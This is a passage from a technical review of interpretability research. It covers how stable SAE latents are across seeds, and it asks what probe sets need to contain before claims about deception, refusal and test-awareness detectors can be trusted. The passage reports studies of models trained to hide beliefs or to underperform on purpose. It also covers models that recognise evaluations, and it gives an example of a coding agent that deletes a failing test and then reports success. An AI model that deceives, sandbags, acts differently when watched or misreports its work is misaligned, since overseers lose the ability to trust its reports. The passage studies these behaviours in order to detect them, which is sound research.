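Adjusting the directions worked slightly better than retraining on 100 million tokens of the new text. The changed loss and the model's own text made little difference here, though both helped more in Pythia-1.4B. On the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment improved the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

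In one test on a close relative of the SAE that reconstructs a layer's output from its input, rotating the directions alone removed all of the measured mismatch but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting by regression without rotating raised the score from 0.74 to 0.85, and doing both raised it to 0.96. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the regression, and a mismatch in directions is only part of the problem.

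The method changes the direction a latent points in, but not which inputs activate it. A label for those inputs is therefore as accurate as before, but a label for the latent's effect on the output may need revision. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a latent's meaning may change in this way. The method also can't create a latent for a concept the SAE never learned, so an SAE with a blurred latent for harm would still have that blurred latent after the adjustment.

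### The same data and a different seed

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different latents, because training starts from random weights that depend on the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as one useful way to break activations down, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

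To find out which latents are stable, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, using the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as having a counterpart in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents had counterparts in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had them in at most 5%.

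The 30% overlap therefore depends on the model, the number of latents and the type of SAE. SAEs with the standard penalty had almost no unstable latents but reconstructed activations less well than SAEs that allow a fixed number of latents to fire on each token. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels mentioned word fragments much more often. Removing them affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But together, the unstable latents in one SAE covered nearly the same part of activation space as those in another, so they were not just noise.

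Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data generated from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but when the seed changed, a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns.

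Researchers can measure seed dependence by retraining with different seeds, and can reduce it by keeping the latents that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such latents, and after brief further training the new SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Retraining on the same data does not remove data dependence, however. If the web text used for training contained too few harmful requests, every SAE trained on it would have the same gap.

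To measure how much an SAE's latents depend on its training data, researchers need to train with several seeds on each dataset. If two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds share 30% of their latents, an overlap of 28% between SAEs trained on different texts is weak evidence that the text matters. The difference between the two overlaps is what indicates the text's effect. Latents for rare concepts are likely to depend on both the dataset and the seed, since they reduce the training loss only a little and seem to be less stable across seeds.

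### Does an "answerability" latent work on other datasets?

Even with a fixed SAE, researchers use data to choose which latent represents a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question from the information it has. The researchers used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, some of which can't be answered from the accompanying passage, and picked the latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then tested these latents on four other datasets: similar questions about short passages, yes-or-no questions, equations with a missing variable, and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities.

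On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear detector about 90%. The detector had an advantage because its training fits thousands of weights to the task. Neither was reliable on the other datasets. In the later of the two layers studied, both did well on equations, and a few latents matched the detector on the short passages. The latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions, and the detector did badly on the celebrities. Overall, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the detectors. Detectors trained on different samples of SQuAD also varied considerably in how well they transferred. Rewording the SQuAD prompt made little difference to either method, so testing several wordings would not have revealed the poor transfer to other datasets.

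When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy for each one. This is too high to be luck, because the best of 131,000 latents performing at chance would score about 60% on the 600 celebrity questions. The SAE therefore had useful latents for each dataset, but a search on SQuAD did not find them. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent.

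A latent that does well on one dataset may not represent answerability. In the celebrity questions, a latent that fires on the names of famous actors would perfectly separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but it would be useless for equations. The SAE may have split answerability into several narrower latents, or the model may have no general representation of it. To look for a general latent, researchers could search several of the datasets together and then test the result on a dataset not used in the search.

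## What a probe set must contain for claims about deception, refusal and test awareness

Researchers could collect thousands of unanswerable questions for the answerability latents, because anyone can check whether a passage contains the answer. Examples of a language model deceiving someone or recognising a test are much harder to collect, and people disagree about which ones count. Developers still have strong reasons to want units for these concepts. For example, a unit that fires whenever a model lies could expose lies that nobody would notice in the text.

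### Why examples are scarce and disputed

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. By this they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It has been hard to get chatbots to deceive people in their normal role, so researchers produce examples artificially. They insert a lie as the model's answer, tell the model to lie, give it a role with a motive for lying, or train it to lie about one subject. Each method has its own sampling frame, and it is often unclear whether the results are deception at all:

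| Example | Why it might not be deception |
|---|---|
| Researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice | The model may have learned a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything |
| A model playing a secret service agent tells the president that a breached facility is secure | The model may be writing fiction |
| Google's Gemini says it is Qwen, another company's model, because its instructions say so | The instructions may have changed what the model believes |
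| A model gives a wrong answer to a hard question | The model may simply be mistaken |

The agent scenario comes from MASK, a widely used test of honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and expression, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the MASK roles, but it was very hard to get it to stop identifying as Qwen.

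Many researchers avoid the question of intent by studying lies instead. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement the model believes is false, and the model's belief as whatever it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. This excludes honest errors but assumes that the belief stays the same under pressure.

The labels can also be wrong. In one dataset, Llama 3.3 70B answers questions about dangerous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gave the right one in a harmless context. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had another model check the labels, and it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. If the checker was right, even a perfect detector would seem to miss about a third of the answers labeled as lies.

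Reading a model's written reasoning gives clearer labels, but as Smith and colleagues point out, every lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning is then labeled honest. A detector could miss all of these lies and still score perfectly against these labels.

### Detectors trained on a simple contrast

The best-known deception detector comes from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They gave a model the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They inserted a factual statement as the model's answer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the detector couldn't learn whether the statement was true. The detector is a linear classifier that uses the activations on the remaining tokens to predict which instruction the model was given.

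In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained this detector on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of the model's own answers. The area under the curve (the chance that a lie scores higher than an honest answer) averaged 0.689, but ranged from 0.984 on one set to 0.374 on part of MASK, where honest answers usually scored higher than lies.

When the team instead trained a detector on part of each test set and tested it on the rest, the area was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two classes, though some of these detectors may have relied on quirks of a single dataset.

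To find out which training choices mattered, the team trained 2,000 deception detectors and compared their scores. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. Adding more statements under the same pair of instructions reduces sampling error, but it doesn't address the much larger variation that comes from how the instructions are worded.

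Matching the instructions to the kind of deception raised the average area under the curve to 0.797. This is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best detector for each test set by its score on that set. A single detector they chose using separate examples reached 0.721.

A test on new topics can miss this problem. *Rift* (2026) used the same role-play template for every lie and a short, direct question for every honest answer. Its detector, trained on facts about one subject, such as geography, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. As the paper acknowledges, a detector that recognised only the template would have done the same.

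Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead varied the kind of truth, training detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each detector scored above 0.95 on its own kind and worked well on the other four. They then tested the detectors on lies told to please the user. The model first answered a science question alone, then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. The detectors scored about 0.55 on these lies, barely better than guessing.

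A detector trained on all the kinds of lie did well on all of them. The first detectors therefore scored low because of their training data, not because the activations lacked the information. But the test included only kinds of lie that the combined detector had been trained on, so its success doesn't show that it would recognise a new kind.

The same study offers a better way to compare two detectors than the cosine between their directions, which made the two "sofa" directions look almost unrelated. If the detectors have weights u and v, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test inputs, the measure is

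uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

This is the correlation between the two detectors' outputs on those inputs. It explained 98% of the variation in how well detectors transferred from one kind of truth to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Because Σ comes from the test inputs, two detectors can be nearly equivalent on one probe set and unrelated on another.

### Lies on instruction and trained lies

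Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether detectors that catch lies told on instruction also catch lies that a model has learned to tell. To get instructed lies, they asked trivia questions that the model could answer, with 64 different instructions to lie and 64 to be honest. To get learned lies, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of making deliberate mistakes in mathematics.

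The table shows the median balanced accuracy and area under the curve. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area, instructed lies | Area, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

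A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answers reached 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours it, because the researchers kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The trained lies differed from the instructed ones in both subject and origin. To separate the effects of these two differences, Cooney and colleagues also instructed an untrained model to hide a belief about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill method still did no better than guessing, so the kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The "did you lie?" detector scored 0.85, so the training probably caused its lower score on the trained version.

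Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the threshold. On the trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill method scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, yet its balanced accuracy was close to 0.5. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, but scores on the new inputs fell in a different range. The inputs used to set a detector's threshold are therefore also part of its probe set.

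Small details of how the threshold is set can change a detector's measured performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their detector caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector classifies each answer by its average token score. With the threshold set from these averages, the detector caught 73.2% of the lies. A likely reason is that long answers supply most of the tokens, so a few short answers with high averages hardly affected the original threshold.

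Scripted examples can sometimes stand in for a model's own lies, as they did in Natarajan and colleagues' tests (a score of 0.984), but researchers can't tell when without testing on the model's own outputs. Al Zami and colleagues report that Kirch and colleagues also found that detectors do worse when trained on text the model didn't write. More varied scripts don't reliably fix this. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the original training contrast with the more varied ones from Natarajan's group, median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others.

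### Lies and honest answers in the same words

A detector can also score well by recognising how lies are usually worded. Al Zami and colleagues studied this with Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. One part contains false "I don't know" answers to dangerous questions that earlier tests showed the model could answer.

For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this part are denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every denial, without using any activations, has an area under the curve of 0.916. For a yes-or-no rule, this area is the average of its accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. The rule flags about 90% of the lies, so roughly 93% of the honest answers must contain no denial.

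To remove this shortcut, the team kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They tested directions that contrast the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters with those when it plays honest ones. Adding characters who deny what they know had improved the ranking of lies on the full dataset, but on the identical replies none of these directions did better on Llama than random directions might.

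The team also built a direction specifically for knowledge. They asked questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, wrote the same denial after each, and took the difference between the average activations. This direction separated lies from identical honest replies in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. The lies and honest replies still followed different questions, so the topic may have contributed to the separation. A more complete set of near misses would match the questions to each other as closely as it matches the replies.

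### Long conversations and real traffic

The most detailed evidence on how well detectors work in real use concerns cyberattacks, for which developers have more examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to identify requests for help with an attack. They trained the detectors discussed below on short inputs and conversations with several turns, then tested them on new inputs of both kinds and on much longer ones.

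| Detector | Missed attacks: short | Missed attacks: long | Missed attacks: several turns | False alarms: short ordinary inputs | False alarms: long ordinary inputs | False alarms: harmless security questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Highest average in any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
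| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The first two detectors make opposite errors on long inputs, which short inputs alone would not have revealed. An average over hundreds of thousands of tokens hardly changes when a few hundred of them score highly, so the first detector can miss them. The second uses the maximum score, and a long harmless input is more likely to contain a token that triggers a false alarm. Taking the highest average over ten tokens works much better.

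The near misses in this test are harmless questions about security, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. The ten-token detector raised false alarms on 6.7% of them, about ten times its rate on ordinary inputs. If the probe set had contained only attacks and ordinary inputs, the detector would have looked much more selective than it is.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high for real traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the ten-token detector keeps the error rates it had on short inputs. In a million requests, it would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real attacks. This is one reason to use a detector as a first filter. When Kramár and colleagues passed the uncertain cases, about 8% of the inputs, to a language model for review, the overall error was lower than with either method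 alone.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusals are easier to collect than lies, but researchers have mostly collected refusals of harmful requests. The refusal direction from the previous section comes from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Chatbots also decline requests that are incomplete, impossible, or better suited to a professional. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in the same way for each of eleven kinds of refusal, using at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal and as many harmless ones.

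| Two kinds of refusal | Cosine between their directions |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and unqualified professional advice | 0.75 |
| Hate speech and incomplete requests | 0.42 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Mistaken refusals of harmless requests and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The directions differ, but adding any of them to Gemma 2 9B's activations had nearly the same effect on how often it refused. The team used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, half of which the model normally refused. Adding any of the eleven directions at high strength made it refuse at least 98% of the harmful prompts and at least 88% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied, with the direction for incomplete requests producing short expressions of confusion and others producing warnings about the law or reminders that the model isn't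 human.

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all work like a single control for whether the model refuses. But when almost every prompt leads to a refusal, the directions have little room to differ. Removing them gave more varied results. Without the direction for hate speech or for help with crimes, Gemma refused none of the harmful prompts. Without the direction for incomplete requests it still refused 34%, and without those for three other kinds unrelated to safety it refused 45%. Llama 3.1 8B still refused between 35% and 64% of harmful prompts, whichever direction the team removed.

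The directions may also differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. Prompts about hate speech and prompts with missing details differ in topic and wording, and a difference between averages includes the effects of both. For each of the eleven kinds, the team listed the 1,000 SAE latents that best separated refused from answered prompts. Between 421 and 591 latents, depending on the layer, were on all eleven lists. A list of 1,000 is long for so few prompts, so some of the shared latents may have little to do with refusing.

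If a direction is derived only from harmful requests, the data can support the label "refusal of harmful requests", but "the refusal feature" is too broad. To justify the broader label, a researcher would need to show that the direction is also active when the model declines an incomplete or impossible request, and inactive when the model answers a question about a dangerous subject.

### When test scenarios look like tests

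Most of the lies in these studies come from invented scenarios. If a model represents such scenarios as tests, a probe set made of them leaves out ordinary use, however many scenarios it contains.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a linear detector for tests on Llama 3.3 70B. On a separate set of prompts, half from tests and half from real use, it had an area under the curve of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length. They then applied it to four datasets that researchers use to evaluate deception detectors:

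| Dataset | Share that looked like a test |
|---|---|
| Insider trading by an AI agent | 100% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 94% |
| Role-play | 81% |
| Short situations with a motive to lie | 37% |

Scripted conversations in which the model behaved deceptively tended to look more like tests than the honest versions did. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they need more evidence for this pattern, but if it holds more widely, a supposed deception detector could be responding partly to signs of a test.

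Asking the models directly gives similar results. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the instructions from MASK scenarios and asked whether they were likely to meet them in real use. All but one of the models found most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who would write such instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often suggested an AI safety researcher. The question may have prompted some of the suspicion, but a model can also suggest, without being asked, that it is being tested. Nguyen and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so when it came across an out-of-place statement during an information retrieval task. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might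 be in an alignment evaluation.

The coverage formula shows how large the resulting error could be. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of lies in recognisable tests but only 20% of lies elsewhere, and 95% of the lies in the target population occur elsewhere. Its true sensitivity is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 0.24, but a researcher who uses only recognisable tests will estimate 0.90. Without data from outside the tests, which weighting can't replace, the researcher can conclude only that the sensitivity lies between 0.045 and 0.995.

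A unit may not behave differently when the model recognises a test, in which case that recognition introduces no bias. But the researcher has to show this with inputs that the model does not represent as tests.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a direction for test awareness in each of six open models, found using 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At the best layer, each direction separated real conversations from MASK prompts with an area under the ROC curve above 0.7. But MASK prompts also differ from ordinary conversations in other ways, such as their elaborate fictional roles, and a direction that responded to these differences could also separate the two sets.

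A probe set for test awareness should also include real conversations that look like tests, and tests built from real conversations. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their detector sometimes misclassified real users' mathematics questions as tests because the questions resembled benchmark problems.

### Examining a claim in a system card

Developers increasingly discuss test awareness in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to a 2026 Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment. The model had mentioned so often that it might be in a test that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

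Such an assessment is meant to describe the model's behaviour in use, but it samples only from the evaluator's scenarios, which don't include ordinary use. The model's frequent mentions of testing are evidence that this omission matters, so the evaluator was right to be cautious. However, the score counts only what the model writes and can't show how often the model represents a scenario as a test without mentioning it.

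A reading of the model's activations could serve as a second source of evidence. In the six models Heidari and colleagues studied, this reading hardly agreed with the models' written answers. A judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK prompts, and the correlation between the judge's score and the internal direction was at most 0.19 in magnitude. In four of the models, it was no higher than for random directions. Yet when the team pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side in some of the models, mentions of testing became more common. A system card that reported few such mentions would therefore be weak evidence that a model had taken the scenarios for real use. A report that an internal unit stayed inactive would also be weak evidence unless the developer had shown that the unit activates on many kinds of tests.

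Google's claim about its cyberattack detectors directly concerns internal activations, and the evidence for it is stronger. Kramár and colleagues claim that their best detectors are about as accurate as Gemini reading the text, at a small fraction of the cost. The population is the requests Gemini's users send, and the sampling frame combines prompts from security experts, generated conversations and samples of user traffic. The test traffic came from a different Google service than the training traffic, so it provides a second source for measuring false alarms.

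The detectors read only requests, not Gemini's answers. The researchers built the long attacks by combining short requests with large amounts of code, so these may not resemble real attacks. The overall error can also mislead, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The linear detector's overall error was only 6.2%, although it missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

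### What the probe set should contain

Each of these failures was invisible in one probe set and obvious in another. Together they suggest what a probe set needs before a claim about such a unit can extend beyond it:

| Contents | A failure that they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Scripted examples and the model's own, both instructed and trained | A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on trained ones |
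| Near misses, such as honest answers in the same words as lies | A rule that flags every denial and reaches an area of 0.916 |
| Fiction and role-play, with honest characters as well as dishonest ones | A perfect score that a detector of one role-play template would also get |
| Several languages and formats | A model that makes deliberate mistakes in mathematics only when the question is in English |
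| Transcripts of AI agents at work | A detector that works on short inputs and misses 99% of attacks in long ones |
| Real traffic | Deception datasets in which up to 100% of the scenarios look like tests |

The case for including several languages in a probe set comes from two kinds of model that Cooney and colleagues trained. One kind underperforms on mathematics questions in English but answers normally in other languages, so a study in English alone would suggest that it always underperforms. The other kind believes that the user is a woman and denies it when asked. A French translation revealed the belief because the model used feminine word endings for the speaker, which the English sentence would not have had. None of the detector scores above compares languages, so we don't know how well these detectors would transfer from one language to another.

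Agent transcripts help with labelling as well as length. When a model contradicts itself in a plain conversation, researchers have to guess which statement it believes. An agent's actions give them more evidence. If a coding agent reports that its program passed every test, but the log shows that it saw a test fail and deleted that test, researchers have much better grounds for calling the report a lie. The transcripts should come from real work where possible, because the insider trading scenarios also involve an agent and all of them looked like tests of the model.

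Real traffic is mainly useful for measuring false alarms. If a detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 random honest conversations, the rule of three puts its false-alarm rate at no more than about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a lie, that could still mean ten false alarms for every lie. Traffic is much less useful for measuring sensitivity, because a random sample will contain few lies and nobody will know which conversations contain them.

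The researcher should report a separate result for each row of the table, and for each kind of lie or refusal within it. An average across them can hide a complete failure. For example, Natarajan and colleagues' average was 0.689 despite the score of 0.374. Each kind also needs enough examples to give a useful estimate. There were 78 identically worded lies from Llama, and with that many examples the margin of error for sensitivity can reach 11 percentage points.

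The probe set will have no examples of some kinds of behavior, including lies that a model tells for its own reasons and never mentions in its reasoning. The researcher should report that the unit's sensitivity to these is unknown.
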